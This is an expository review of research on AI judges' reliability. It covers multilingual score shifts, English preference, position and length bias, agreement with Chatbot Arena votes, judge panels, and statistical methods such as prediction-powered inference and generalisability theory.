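An AI judge that gives different verdicts on translations of the same answer may be erratic, or it may favour some languages over others. Two studies from 2026 found that judges favour some languages, but the studies differ on which ones. In one, judges gave higher scores to answers in lower-resource languages than to the same answers in English. In the other, most judges tended to choose the English answer when comparing it with one in another language.

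### Higher scores for the same answers

In *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores*, Zhou, Resck and colleagues (2026) had eight open-weight models score the same 400 answers in 23 languages. Four were prompted judges, which graded from 1 to 5 at temperature 0: Aya Expanse 32B, Qwen 2.5 72B, Llama 3.1 70B and M-Prometheus 14B, which was trained to judge in many languages. The other four were reward models, which rate an answer's quality with a single number that developers can use to train other models.

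The prompted judges gave the Hindi answers an average of 3.71, the English ones 3.25 and the Italian ones 3.20. Hindi was an outlier, as the other 22 languages were within 0.31 points of one another. The reward models scored Greek highest and English lowest, about one standard deviation apart. They tended to give higher scores to languages that were less common on the web (a rank correlation of −0.81), and this tendency was weaker among the prompted judges. These languages are lower-resource only relative to the others tested, because the researchers list all 23 as middle- or high-resource, with Hindi in the high class.

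The researchers also tested two "frontier" judges. On safety questions, the gap between the highest- and lowest-scoring languages was 0.63 points for GPT-4.1-mini and 1.28 for Qwen3-32B, and English was among the three lowest in every test. Neither model was close to the frontier by July 2026, so it isn't known whether the strongest judges behave the same way.

The study did not control for translation quality. It describes the translations as fully human, but *M-RewardBench* (Gureja, Miranda and colleagues, 2024), which introduced the data set, used Google Translate and then had people check the results and remove faulty items. Native speakers of Hindi, Indonesian and Spanish afterwards agreed with the original preference on 94% to 98% of a sample. The better answer therefore nearly always stayed better, but translation may have smoothed over mistakes in the worse one. That could explain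 some of the gap between English, the original language, and the others, but it doesn't easily explain why Hindi scored so much higher than Italian.

Zhou, Resck and colleagues also translated the grading instructions, so the judges may have read a slightly different scale in each language. Such details can greatly affect results. In *Confidence as a Tie-Breaker*, Datta and Baitalik tested whether judges penalise cautious wording in English, Hindi, Bengali and a Hindi-English mix. A small pilot suggested a large penalty on single answers, but it mostly disappeared after they repaired their multilingual templates. Still, the instructions can't fully explain the shift that Zhou, Resck and colleagues found, because it was clearest in the reward models, which received no instructions.

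### A fixed pass mark

Researchers usually validate judges by pairwise accuracy, the share of pairs in which the better answer gets the higher score. Within one language, this can't reveal a shift in scores. If a judge adds the same bonus b to every answer in a language, a good answer's score g and a bad answer's score h both rise by b, and the order stays the same:

$$g + b > h + b \iff g > h$$

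Suppose a judge scores answers to four questions from 1 to 10 and gives every Hindi answer one point more than its English original.

| Question | Good answer, English | Bad answer, English | Good answer, Hindi | Bad answer, Hindi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 4 | 7 | 5 |
| 2 | 7 | 5 | 8 | 6 |
| 3 | 5 | 3 | 6 | 4 |
| 4 | 8 | 5 | 9 | 6 |

The judge's pairwise accuracy is 100% in both languages. But with a pass mark of 6, the judge passes three of the eight English answers, all good, and six of the eight Hindi answers, two of them bad.

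Zhou, Resck and colleagues measured this effect by setting each model's pass mark at its median score. For the reward models, the acceptance rates of the most and least favoured languages differed by 33 percentage points on average, and by 43 on the harder chat questions. One reward model, Skywork-LLaMA-8B, accepted 23% of the English safety answers and 67% of the Ukrainian ones. A bad answer that accepted the premise of the question "Why does free speech lead to hate speech?" scored −4.51 in English and failed, while its Ukrainian translation scored +3.57 and passed.

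The researchers warn that harmful content in lower-resource languages is therefore more likely to get through safety filters. Their results support this for reward models, but not for the four prompted judges. On the safety questions, those judges gave lower average scores than English to 12 of the 22 other languages, including Hebrew, Arabic and Ukrainian.

A simple correction is to subtract each language's average shift, which means using a separate pass mark for each language. This reduced the average gap in acceptance rates from 33.4 to 11.6 points. The researchers also report that it removed 100% of the variation between the language averages, which subtracting the averages does by definition. Separate pass marks depend on the system identifying the language correctly. When the researchers wrapped Hindi content in English text, a standard tool labelled 44% of the prompts as English.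 Under the lower English pass mark, acceptance rose from 50% to 75%.

### Generous, or unable to see the mistakes?

According to the appendix, Zhou, Resck and colleagues scored only the worse answer of each pair. This changes how to read the main result, because a higher score in Hindi could mean either that a judge scores all Hindi answers leniently or that it misses the faults in bad ones.

Son, Yoon and colleagues (2024), in *MM-Eval*, had already found signs of the second. They took reading-comprehension tests in 122 languages and made a bad version of each by mixing up the passages, questions and options in the same way in every language. The bad versions tended to score higher in lower-resource languages than in better-resourced ones, while the good versions tended to score lower. The scores moved towards the middle, as one would expect of a judge that can't tell good versions from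 bad.

This would also resolve an older disagreement about pointwise scoring. Several earlier studies reported lower scores for lower-resource languages. Fu and Liu, who are often cited for this finding, had their judges evaluate correct reference answers.

Some of the July study's figures support the same conclusion. If the judges only added a bonus, their pairwise accuracy would not change with the language, but Skywork-LLaMA-8B's accuracy on chat questions was 99% in English, 83% in Hindi and 74% in Hebrew. Only one of the eight models averaged above 90%, although the researchers call accuracy uniformly high. The reward models' scores were also most spread out in English and least in Persian, Turkish and Hindi. There may be a bonus as well, but measuring it would require scores for the good answers.

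Zhou, Resck and colleagues suggest that judges are more generous when they are uncertain. Their main measure is the total surprise of a model at the text, where t_j is the j-th token and c is the question:

$$\text{NLL} = -\sum_j \log P(t_j \mid t_{<j}, c)$$

Languages with a higher total got higher scores (a rank correlation of 0.81). But for one Llama-based model, the average surprise per token was about 33 in every language listed. A model guessing blindly among Llama 3's roughly 128,000 tokens would average 11.8, so something probably went wrong in the calculation. If the average is the same everywhere, the total depends only on the number of tokens, and the Hebrew texts had about 2.6 times as many as the English ones. Language still predicted the scores after the researchers controlled for this total, but the total is a poor control for fluency.

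Other measures of uncertainty are more convincing. The researchers sampled five judgments per answer from each of two prompted judges, and languages where those judgments disagreed more also got higher scores (correlations of 0.65 and 0.68). This fits both explanations, since a judge that can't find the mistakes would also be uncertain.

### An English answer against a foreign one

In *Fairness or Fluency?*, Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) tested seven judges in January: GPT-5.1, two Qwen3 models, Llama 3.3 70B, Aya Expanse 32B, Prometheus 2 and M-Prometheus 14B. They used exam questions that professional translators had put into 14 languages, including Swahili and Yoruba, and kept the 11,478 whose options contained real text in every language. The judge had to choose between the correct option and a wrong one, one in English and the other in another language. The prompt told it to ignore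 the language. The researchers swapped the order of the options for every judge except GPT-5.1, which they left out to save money, so position bias may distort that model's results.

The two options differ in meaning, so simply counting English wins for a single arrangement would prove nothing. The researchers instead compared a judge's accuracy when the correct option was in English with its accuracy when the correct option was in the other language:

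$$\text{English preference} = \text{Acc}_{\text{English correct}} - \text{Acc}_{\text{other correct}}$$

If a judge is right 80% of the time when the English option is correct and 60% of the time when the other option is correct, its English preference is 20 points. It picks the English option in 80% of the first group of cases and 40% of the second, or 60% overall if the groups are the same size.

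When the question was in English, most judges preferred the English option for most languages. The sizes of these preferences appear only in charts. When the question was in the other language, Aya still preferred English for nearly every language, M-Prometheus preferred the other language almost every time, and several judges varied by language. Saying that most judges favour English is therefore too broad, because some seem to favour an answer in the language of the question. A user would normally want that, although the prompt had ruled it out.

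To check whether the judges were just favouring more fluent text, the researchers measured perplexity, which is high when a model assigns a text low probability. They first had GPT-4.1 rewrite both options in the judge's own style, so that unfamiliar phrasing would not count against either. For M-Prometheus, lower perplexity correlated weakly with stronger preference (about −0.3 to −0.4). Language and perplexity together predicted the judge's preference better than perplexity alone, with the largest improvement for Yoruba and the smallest for languages such as Chinese. The researchers acknowledge that errors in the perplexity figures would make language look more important than it is. They relied on the professional translation and did not check its quality separately.

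### Two judges in both studies

Both studies used Aya Expanse 32B and M-Prometheus 14B as judges, so a difference in judges does not easily explain why the studies disagree.

Across the four kinds of question in the July study, Aya gave English answers an average score of 3.84, the lowest of all 23 languages, and Hindi answers 4.32. Yet the January study used Aya as its example of a judge that prefers English whatever the language of the question. M-Prometheus scored English fourth-highest of the 23 languages, but when it chose between an English answer and one in the language of a non-English question, it preferred the non-English answer. For these two judges, at least, the scores they gave to single answers did not predict which language they preferred when comparing two answers.

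So the choice of models probably doesn't fully explain the conflict. The material could also contribute, since one study used bad answers to varied requests and the other used pairs of exam options. If judges miss mistakes in lower-resource languages, a bad Hindi answer can get a high score without the judge favouring Hindi. The format may matter too. A judge that sees only a Hindi answer might score it by a standard specific to Hindi, as a teacher does with a language learner's essay, but it couldn't do this when comparing the answer with an English one. Nobody seems to have tested this.

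An experiment to settle this would need one set of good and bad answers, checked human translations of them, and the same judges throughout. Each judge would score every answer alone, with instructions in one language. It would then compare each answer with its translation, in both orders and with the question in each language, and could declare a tie. If Hindi answers, both good and bad, scored half a point higher alone but lost to their English originals side by side, the judging format would be responsible for the opposite results. If only the bad Hindi answers scored higher, the apparent generosity would be a failure to notice mistakes. Using two independent translations of each answer would show how much of the difference came from the translator.

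### Chinese translations against their English originals

Yin (2026), in *Does the Judge Prefer English?*, ran a small part of this experiment in a test called Judge-LS. Yin started with LLMBar, a set of 419 pairs of answers in which one clearly follows the instructions better, and told GPT-4.1 Mini to translate each pair into Chinese and into a mixture of Chinese and English, preserving every mistake. An automatic check flagged 19 items for suspicious changes in length or numbers, and leaving them out made little difference. No bilingual person checked the rest.

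Four judges compared the two answers in each version, in both orders. They also compared the better English answer with its Chinese translation, where the right verdict is a tie. The last two columns of the table show the results of this second test.

| Judge | Accuracy, English | Accuracy, Chinese | Verdicts that changed | English version preferred | Chinese version preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
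| GPT-4.1 Mini | 78.8% | 72.8% | 14.4% | 0.7% | 3.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 78.9% | 74.3% | 14.2% | 2.6% | 15.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 87.8% | 83.7% | 11.1% | 3.1% | 4.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 90.5% | 87.8% | 11.1% | 0.7% | 1.8% |

None of the four judges preferred English. They called most of these pairs ties and chose Chinese more often in the rest, though the preference was substantial only for Claude Haiku 4.5. This is the cleanest evidence so far on mixed pairs, because the two answers have the same content, and it goes against the January result. But it covers only good answers and only Chinese, a language with plenty of training data. Yin also doesn't state the language of the question, and that language made a big difference in January. The January judges had to pick an answer, so a very slight preference could decide close pairs that Yin's judges would have called ties.

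All four judges were less accurate in Chinese, either because they judge Chinese less well or because the translation blurred the difference between the answers. Changing the language altered verdicts about as often as swapping the order of the English answers did. Some of the verdicts that changed with the language did so because of ordinary noise, but Yin didn't repeat the English requests to measure how many.

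### Position and length bias outside English

Researchers have hardly measured whether a judge's position or length bias in English predicts its bias in other languages. The best evidence on position bias comes from Yin's data. The table shows how often the verdict changed when the answers swapped places, and each judge's lean towards the first answer. The lean is the share of verdicts for the first answer minus half of all verdicts that weren't ties, in percentage points.

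| Judge | Changed, English | Changed, Chinese | Changed, mixed | Lean, English | Lean, Chinese | Lean, mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 15.0% | 16.7% | 19.1% | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13.6% | 15.3% | 18.4% | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10.3% | 16.0% | 22.2% | 5 | 7 | 10 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 9.3% | 11.5% | 12.7% | 3 | 4 | 3 |

Every judge was more sensitive to the order of the answers in Chinese than in English, and most sensitive in mixed text. The English figures would have been a fair guide for DeepSeek, which was the steadiest in all three versions, but badly misleading for Gemini, which was second-steadiest in English and the least steady in mixed text, where its bias towards the first answer doubled. Claude's position bias disappeared in mixed text even though more of its verdicts changed with the order, because the changes in the two directions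 cancelled out.

*BabelJudge* (KC, 2026) tested both biases in English, Hindi, Arabic and Swahili. The method needs no human labels because it damages a good answer, for example by cutting off the end, shuffling the sentences or changing the numbers, so the judge should always prefer the original. To test for length bias, it pads the answer with repeated text (only one sentence under the published formula), so that the worse answer is longer.

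| Language | Accuracy | Same verdict in both orders | Position bias | Padded answer preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 81.5% | 63% | +0.07 | 7.5% |
| Hindi | 83.5% | 67% | +0.09 | 25.0% |
| Arabic | 77.0% | 64% | −0.04 | 17.5% |
| Swahili | 66.0% | 48% | −0.08 | 17.5% |

Position bias here is the original's win rate when it comes first minus its win rate when it comes second. All four values are within two standard errors of zero, so the apparent reversal between English and Swahili could be due to chance. The length figure for Hindi is more than three times the English one (10 verdicts out of 40 against 3 out of 40), but each set of 40 comes from only ten original answers. The answers also differed between languages, so the judge may have found some of them easier.

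KC tested a single judge, a compressed version of Qwen2.5-7B, and describes the sample as too small for stable estimates. One of its five methods of damaging answers removes capitalised words and others that look like names. Hindi and Arabic have no capital letters, so this method may have left some answers in those languages almost intact, and the judge would then have been choosing between two nearly identical texts.

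The paper's figures don't support its main claim that accuracy understates how much less reliable the judge is in Swahili than in Hindi. KC combines accuracy, consistency and the two biases into a reliability score, which is 0.714 for Hindi and 0.550 for Swahili. KC calls this a gap of 23 points, but it is 16 points, or 23%. The accuracy gap is larger in points, at 17.5, and nearly the same in relative terms. The low Swahili accuracy is still a good reason not to use this judge in Swahili, but the study is too small to show whether the judge's position or length bias differs between the two languages.

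## Changing the judge: a preregistered test against human votes

People who compare AI systems without human labels often check the result with a second AI judge from another company. If both judges prefer the same system, the conclusion seems safer. In *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, Han and Kim (2026) used material that already had human votes to test how much safer it is. They preregistered four hypotheses, and the one about rankings failed.

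### Five judges, nine systems and 4,000 votes

Chatbot Arena is a website where users type a request, read answers from two anonymous systems and vote for the better one. Han and Kim took 4,000 of these "battles" from a public release of votes cast between April and July 2025. They kept only battles with a single request and a clear winner. The battles covered nine systems and 33 of the 36 possible pairings.

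The judges were Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 from Anthropic, GPT-6 Luna from OpenAI, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite from Google. Each judge read every battle in both orders. A system won only if the judge chose it both times, and any other result counted as a tie.

The first hypothesis came from earlier studies, which had found that judges can disagree with people about many individual answers and still rank the systems in much the same order as people do. Han and Kim predicted that the median kappa between judges and voters would be below 0.6, but that the median correlation between their rankings would be above 0.8.

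To turn battles into a ranking, they used the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each system a strength s. The probability that system i beats system j is

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{s_i}{s_i + s_j}$$

A system with strength 3 should therefore beat one with strength 1 in 75% of their battles. The strengths are chosen to best fit all the results together, so the model can also use common opponents to rank two systems that never met. Han and Kim fitted it once to the human votes and once to each judge's verdicts, then compared the rankings by Kendall's tau, which here depends on how many of the 36 pairs of systems the two rankings put in opposite orders.

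| Judge | Kappa | Ties | Agreement with voters, ties excluded (estimate) | Kendall's tau | Pairs in the wrong order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.30 | 14.9% | 70% | 0.89 | 2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.27 | 17.5% | 69% | 0.89 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.22 | 13.3% | 64% | 0.67 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.20 | 11.6% | 63% | 0.67 | 6 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.05 | 22.1% | 54% | 0.17 | 15 |

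The median kappa was 0.22, well below 0.6 as predicted. Ties explain only a little of this. The voters had picked a winner in every battle, so each tie by a judge counts as a disagreement. If t is the share of ties, a is the agreement on the other battles, and voters chose the left and right answers about equally often, then

$$\kappa \approx \frac{(1-t)(2a-1)}{1+t}$$

Solving for a gives the estimates in the table. Without its ties, the median judge would have a kappa of about 0.28, which is still low.

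The rankings did not hold up as predicted. A tau above 0.8 allows at most three pairs in the wrong order, but the median judge had six. Luna had 15, and a random ranking would average 18. Tau varied far less with the language of the request than with the judge. Luna's tau was 0.11 on English battles and 0.17 on the others, while Haiku's was 0.94 and 0.89.

Han and Kim had also registered a sixth judge, an open-weight model, but dropped it after seeing the results of the three Claude judges, because they didn't open another hosting account. The timing would normally be suspicious, but dropping the judge can't have changed the outcome, because even a perfect tau of 1 from it would have raised the median only to 0.78. At the same stage, they changed the rule for taking a majority vote of the judges, but none of the four hypotheses uses that vote.

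Nine systems is a small sample for a rank correlation. Han and Kim simulated judges that disagreed with voters as often as the real ones did, but at random, and every real judge's tau fell within the range of the simulated taus. So tau alone can't show whether a judge differs systematically from voters or just makes many random mistakes.

### When two judges agree

The second hypothesis was that a judge's conclusion is more likely to match the human one when a judge from another company reaches it too. A conclusion is a finding that the judge's win rate for one system over another differs from 50% by more than chance would explain. The human votes supported such a conclusion for 23 of the 33 pairs of systems. Han and Kim used the three cheap judges, one from each company, to avoid confusing differences between companies with differences between large and small models.

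| Source | Conclusions on the 23 pairs | Same as the voters' |
|---|---|---|
| Haiku | 23 | 22 |
| Flash-Lite | 23 | 22 |
| Luna | 14 | 7 |
| Haiku and Flash-Lite agree | 23 | 22 |
| Haiku and Luna agree | 8 | 7 |
| Flash-Lite and Luna agree | 8 | 7 |

Precision, the share of conclusions that match the voters', averaged 80% for single judges and 90% for pairs of judges. The hypothesis held, with a gain of 10 percentage points (95% interval 5 to 19). But all of the gain came from adding a second judge to Luna, whose own conclusions were no better than chance. Adding Flash-Lite to Haiku would have gained nothing. Adding Luna to Haiku would have removed 15 of Haiku's 22 correct conclusions and kept its only wrong one, leaving conclusions for just 35% of the pairs being compared.

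The result depends heavily on one judge, Luna, which ran with reasoning switched off, so Han and Kim can't tell whether its poor result came from the model or the setting. The dropped sixth judge matters more here than for the rankings, because it would have raised the number of cross-provider pairs from three to six.

Without human votes, a user who sees two judges agree can't tell whether both are right or both made the same mistake. Suppose two judges are each right on 80% of yes/no questions. If their errors are independent, they agree on 68% of the questions and are right on 94% of those. If they make exactly the same errors, they agree on every question but are right on only 80%, so their agreement is less reliable even though it is more frequent.

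Haiku and Flash-Lite agreed on all 23 pairs. Both reached the same conclusion as the human voters nearly every time, but a user couldn't have known that from the verdicts alone. Frequent disagreement between judges is more useful because it means that at least one is unreliable. It doesn't identify which one, and a user might well have trusted the newer GPT-6 Luna over Haiku.

### When more verdicts don't help

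Han and Kim also tested how many verdicts a judge needs to reliably pick the system that voters preferred overall. For each pair of systems, they drew 1,000 random samples of 25, 50 and 100 verdicts and looked for the smallest size at which 95% of the samples favoured that system. The table covers the 23 pairs on which voters split at least 60 to 40.

| Source | 25 enough | 50 needed | 100 needed | Never reached |
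|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human votes | 15 | 7 | 1 | 0 |
| Haiku | 22 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Flash-Lite | 22 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Sonnet | 14 | 3 | 0 | 6 |
| Opus | 14 | 1 | 0 | 8 |
| Luna | 3 | 3 | 1 | 16 |

They had predicted that a judge would typically need at most twice as many verdicts as human votes. This held for every judge except Luna, but a median over three coarse sizes doesn't show how often a judge's verdicts were never enough. That happened on 26% of the pairs for Sonnet, 35% for Opus and 70% for Luna. As with majority votes over repeated runs, more verdicts can't correct a judge that tends to pick the wrong side.

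Picking the right winner took fewer verdicts from Haiku and Flash-Lite than votes from people. A sample of 25 votes picks the right winner 95% of the time only if the winning system wins about two thirds of its battles or more, so these judges' verdicts must have been more lopsided than the voters'. Han and Kim attribute this to the judges' verdicts being less noisy than individual votes where the judges share the voters' preference.

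### Three judges against one voter

The fourth hypothesis was that judges disagree with voters on the same battles. In the 2,351 battles where none of the three cheap judges declared a tie, all three disagreed with the voter 15.8% of the time. If their disagreements were independent, this would have happened 3.5% of the time.

This sounds like a shared bias, but each battle has only one vote, and that vote may be odd. Suppose voters go against the general preference 25% of the time and each judge does so 15% of the time, all independently. Each judge then disagrees with the voter in 32.5% of battles. Multiplying the three rates predicts that all three will disagree in 3.4%, but they actually do in 15.6%, because one odd vote puts every good judge on the other side. These are almost exactly the published figures, with no shared bias at all. (The example makes the judges equally good, which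 Luna was not.)

Han and Kim describe this only as co-occurring disagreement. They add that the three judges shared only one wrong conclusion when results were compared by system pair, where odd votes average out. The judges also jointly disagreed with the voters less often when the voters' preference between two systems was stronger. Both findings are consistent with noise in the votes causing the joint disagreement.

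An analysis by Arena (2026), which collected the votes, suggests the opposite. As Han and Kim describe it, twelve models judged 1,460 English battles from 2026 and agreed with one another far more often than with the voter. Even when all twelve chose the same answer, the voter agreed only 60.6% of the time. If unusual votes alone explained this, voters would have gone against the general preference in about 39% of the battles where all the judges agreed. That seems high, so the judges probably share some preferences that voters don't. Tie votes, if the analysis included them, would also lower the 60.6% figure.

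Arena's main finding is that judges choose their own responses 70% more often than people choose them. The figure is relative, so if voters chose a model's answers in 40% of its battles, the model would choose them in 68%. Like the early comparisons with human votes, this figure can't distinguish self-preference from a preference for a style.

### Which companies' systems each judge favours

In a secondary analysis, also planned in advance, Han and Kim compared each judge's scores with the human votes, company by company. The table gives the difference in percentage points, counting a tie as half a win. Each judge's own company is in bold.

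| Judge | Anthropic | Google | OpenAI | Mistral | Alibaba |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus | **+10.1** | +8.1 | −1.9 | −15.9 | −19.0 |
| Sonnet | **+7.2** | +9.1 | +0.2 | −15.4 | −16.9 |
| Haiku | **−10.4** | +12.6 | +9.9 | −6.6 | −3.2 |
| Luna | +24.5 | −11.4 | **−7.4** | −12.5 | −14.5 |
| Flash-Lite | −11.0 | **+15.5** | +12.5 | −10.5 | −6.2 |

Han and Kim conclude that Opus, Sonnet and Flash-Lite favour their own company's systems, that Haiku disfavours them, and that Luna has no clear preference for its own company's systems but strongly favours Anthropic's. Judges therefore do not always favour their own company's systems, and the results differ even among Opus, Sonnet and Haiku, which come from the same company.

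A simpler explanation for the Haiku and Flash-Lite figures may be that both judges share the voters' preferences but apply them with less noise. Voters ranked the three Claude systems last and put Google and OpenAI systems in the top four places. A less noisy judge with the same preferences would produce more lopsided results, which would appear in this table as bias toward Google and OpenAI and against Anthropic. Haiku and Flash-Lite have almost the same profile, although they come from different companies. Haiku may not be biased against Claude in particular, and Flash-Lite scores Google's systems only 2.9 points higher than Haiku does.

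That explanation doesn't work for Opus, Sonnet or Luna, which rated the Claude systems higher than voters did. Opus and Sonnet both ranked Claude Opus 4 fourth of the nine systems, while voters ranked it seventh. Bias towards their own company's models is an unlikely reason, because OpenAI's Luna favoured the Claude systems most. A preference for Claude's writing style would fit all three judges. Training data can also create links between models. Li (2026), in *Preference Leakage*, found that judges favour related "student" models, which are trained on another model's output. Nobody has shown that this happened here.

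All five judges rated the Mistral and Alibaba systems lower than voters did. Each figure is an average over at least 870 battles, so odd votes can't explain the differences. This is better evidence than the 15.8% that judges share a taste, though it doesn't show whether the judges or the voters were right.

### Panels of judges

In *Replacing Judges with Juries*, Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues (2024) popularized the idea of combining judges from different companies. They pooled the verdicts of three small models, Command R, Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5, and compared the panel with GPT-4, then the usual judge. On Natural Questions, where the judge checked answers against a reference, the panel's kappa with human raters was 0.76, compared with 0.63 for GPT-4. The panel's ranking of systems was also closer to Chatbot Arena's (a tau of 0.78 against 0.67), and the panel cost less than a seventh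 as much as GPT-4.

Much of that advantage came from GPT-4's weak performance as a judge. Telling it not to "overthink" raised its kappa to 0.73. Claude 3 Haiku alone scored 0.75, almost as high as the panel, and it scored slightly higher than the panel on one of the other two question sets. The panel did beat each of its members at ranking systems, where the best single member had a tau of 0.73.

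A panel helps most when its members make different mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how far they do, with nine models from seven families. The main task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Each item had labels from 100 people, which avoids the problem of the single odd vote. If k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between two judges' errors, the number of independent votes that the panel is worth is

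$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\varphi}$$

With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, the effective number of independent judges is 2.18. When all nine gave the same label, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% for independent judges. Many of the items were ambiguous, which could make judges err together, but the effective number was still only 2.67 on items where at least 80% of people had agreed.

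Using judges from different companies barely reduced the correlation between their errors. The average correlation was 0.39 for judges from different companies and about 0.44 for judges from the same company, and the highest (0.60) was between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. This weakens the cross-provider check, which relies on different companies' models failing in different ways.

Kohli also found that the best single judge matched or beat the panel. On one data set, it was right on 84.2% of the items and the panel on 77.7%. Han and Kim found something similar: a majority vote of their five judges had a tau of 0.78, below the 0.89 of the best two. Still, a panel is a useful safeguard for someone who can't test the judges first, as it was in Fu and Liu's multilingual tests. In Han and Kim's data, the majority vote reached a conclusion on 21 of the 23 pairs and matched the voters on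 20 of those (95%), while the five single judges averaged 84%. But a panel's unanimous agreement is much weaker evidence than the number of judges suggests.

### How many human labels a judge can save

A second judge can't replace human labels, but researchers may be able to use fewer of them. People can score a small sample of answers, and researchers can use those scores to correct a judge's scores on a large sample. Suppose a judge passes 70% of 10,000 answers. On 200 answers that people also check, it passes 72% and they pass 66%. The judge's pass rate is about 6 points too high, so the corrected rate is 64%. This method, called prediction-powered inference, removes the bias on average, whatever its cause.

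Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, proved how much it can save. If ρ is the correlation between the judge's scores and the human ones, then even with unlimited verdicts, each human label is worth at most

$$\frac{1}{1-\rho^2}$$

labels. They also proved that ρ² is at most one half when the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates. In that case a judge can at best halve the number of human labels.

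The limit is so low because a judge's errors can be as common as the failures it is supposed to find. In one example, a model answers 90 of 100 questions correctly, and a judge gets 10 of its 100 verdicts wrong. In the best case, the judge flags all ten bad answers and ten good ones. Half its flags are then false, ρ² is 0.44, and 100 human labels are worth 180. If the judge instead misses five bad answers and wrongly flags five good ones, ρ² is 0.20 and the 100 labels are worth only 125.

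Without correction, such a judge can reverse a ranking. Suppose a judge answers 80 of 100 yes/no questions correctly and marks every answer wrong that differs from its own. Model A gets those 80 and 10 more right, and model B gets those 80 and 15 more right. On the 20 questions the judge gets wrong, it marks the models' right answers wrong and their wrong answers right, so A scores 90 and B scores 85, although B is better.

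Dorner and colleagues checked the limit on MMLU and MT-Bench. The gain was below a factor of two in nearly every case, and often far below. The main exception was strong models judging the much weaker Llama 2 7B. The proof also allows for larger gains when checking an answer is much easier than producing it, as is often the case for a program that people can test.

Han and Kim had planned to try prediction-powered inference on their battles but didn't. Their published figures suggest that it would have saved few votes. Flash-Lite was closest to the voters, but its scores had a correlation of only roughly 0.38 with single votes, so adding any number of its verdicts to 100 votes would give a less precise estimate than 120 votes alone. Yet on nearly every pair, 25 verdicts from Flash-Lite alone were enough to identify the voters' favourite. These results don't conflict, because the sec­ond helps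 only someone who already knows that Flash-Lite shares the voters' preferences and Luna doesn't. Han and Kim recommend collecting a small set of human labels to check this before choosing a judge.

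## How many judges, prompts, items and runs a claim needs

Verdicts vary with the judge, the prompt wording, the item and the run, and most studies measure the effect of only one of these at a time. Generalisability theory provides a way to measure all four effects on one scale. Lee Cronbach and colleagues set it out in 1972 for tests of people, where a student's mark depends partly on the examiner and the essay topic. For AI judges, it can be used to predict how reliable scores would be with more judges, prompts, items or runs.

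### Objects, facets and designs

The object of measurement is what the scores are meant to distinguish, such as answers or AI systems. A facet is a condition that could have been different, such as the judge, the prompt wording or the run. The researcher has to decide which alternatives for each facet would have been equally acceptable. Kishore, whose tutorial applies the theory to AI judges, warns against treating a paraphrase that adds a criterion as just another wording, because it is a different instrument.

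In a crossed design, every level of one facet is combined with every level of another, for example when every judge scores every answer under every prompt. In a nested design, each level of one facet occurs with only one level of another. Runs are usually nested within judges, because the third run of one judge doesn't correspond to the third run of another.

The theory treats a score as a sum of effects. For answer p, prompt q, judge m and run r:

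$$X_{pqmr} = \mu + a_p + b_q + c_m + (ab)_{pq} + (ac)_{pm} + (bc)_{qm} + (abc)_{pqm} + e_{pqmr}$$

Here μ is the overall average, and a, b and c are the effects of the answer, the prompt and the judge. The terms in brackets are interactions, and e is the effect of the run and everything else.

A strict judge has a negative c_m, which lowers all the judge's scores. The interaction (ac)_pm is large when a judge rates one answer higher or lower than the judge's usual strictness would predict, so it can change the order of the answers. Each variance component is the variance of one of these effects.

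The work has two stages. A generalisability study (G-study) estimates the components from a crossed design. A decision study (D-study) then uses them to predict the reliability of other designs, without any new data. For scores averaged over n_q prompts, n_m judges and n_r runs, the relative error is

$$\sigma^2_\delta = \frac{\sigma^2_{pq}}{n_q} + \frac{\sigma^2_{pm}}{n_m} + \frac{\sigma^2_{pqm}}{n_q n_m} + \frac{\sigma^2_e}{n_q n_m n_r}$$

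and the generalisability coefficient is the share of the variance that belongs to the answers:

$$E\rho^2 = \frac{\sigma^2_p}{\sigma^2_p + \sigma^2_\delta}$$

A judge's strictness doesn't affect the relative error, because it shifts every answer's score by the same amount. It does matter when scores are compared with a fixed pass mark or across studies that used different judges. In those cases, researchers add the variance components for prompts, judges and their interaction to the error.

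### A worked example with simulated data

The tutorial's example uses the 7,200 simulated scores in which Kishore hid a length bias. They cover every combination of 120 answers, three judges, four prompts and five runs.

| Source of variation | Variance component | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Answers | 1.089 | 67.5% |
| Prompts | 0.053 | 3.3% |
| Judges | 0.077 | 4.8% |
| Answers × prompts | 0.052 | 3.2% |
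| Answers × judges | 0.154 | 9.5% |
| Prompts × judges | 0.009 | 0.5% |
| Answers × prompts × judges | 0.072 | 4.5% |
| Runs and everything else | 0.108 | 6.7% |

With one prompt, one judge and one run, the relative error is 0.052 + 0.154 + 0.072 + 0.108 = 0.386. The coefficient is 1.089 / (1.089 + 0.386), or 0.74. The same formula gives the coefficient for larger designs.

| Prompts | Judges | Runs | Scores per answer | Relative error | Coefficient |
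|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.386 | 0.74 |
| 1 | 1 | 5 | 5 | 0.300 | 0.78 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 0.212 | 0.84 |
| 1 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 0.163 | 0.87 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 0.148 | 0.88 |
| 4 | 3 | 1 | 12 | 0.079 | 0.93 |

Five runs help least because they reduce only the last component, from 0.108 to 0.022. Three judges cost less and reduce three of the four error terms.

Repeat agreement gave no hint of this. Its median was 0.93 for a single judge and prompt, because a judge's odd opinion of a particular answer recurs in every run. Repeated runs therefore count that opinion as part of the signal, along with the effects of the prompt:

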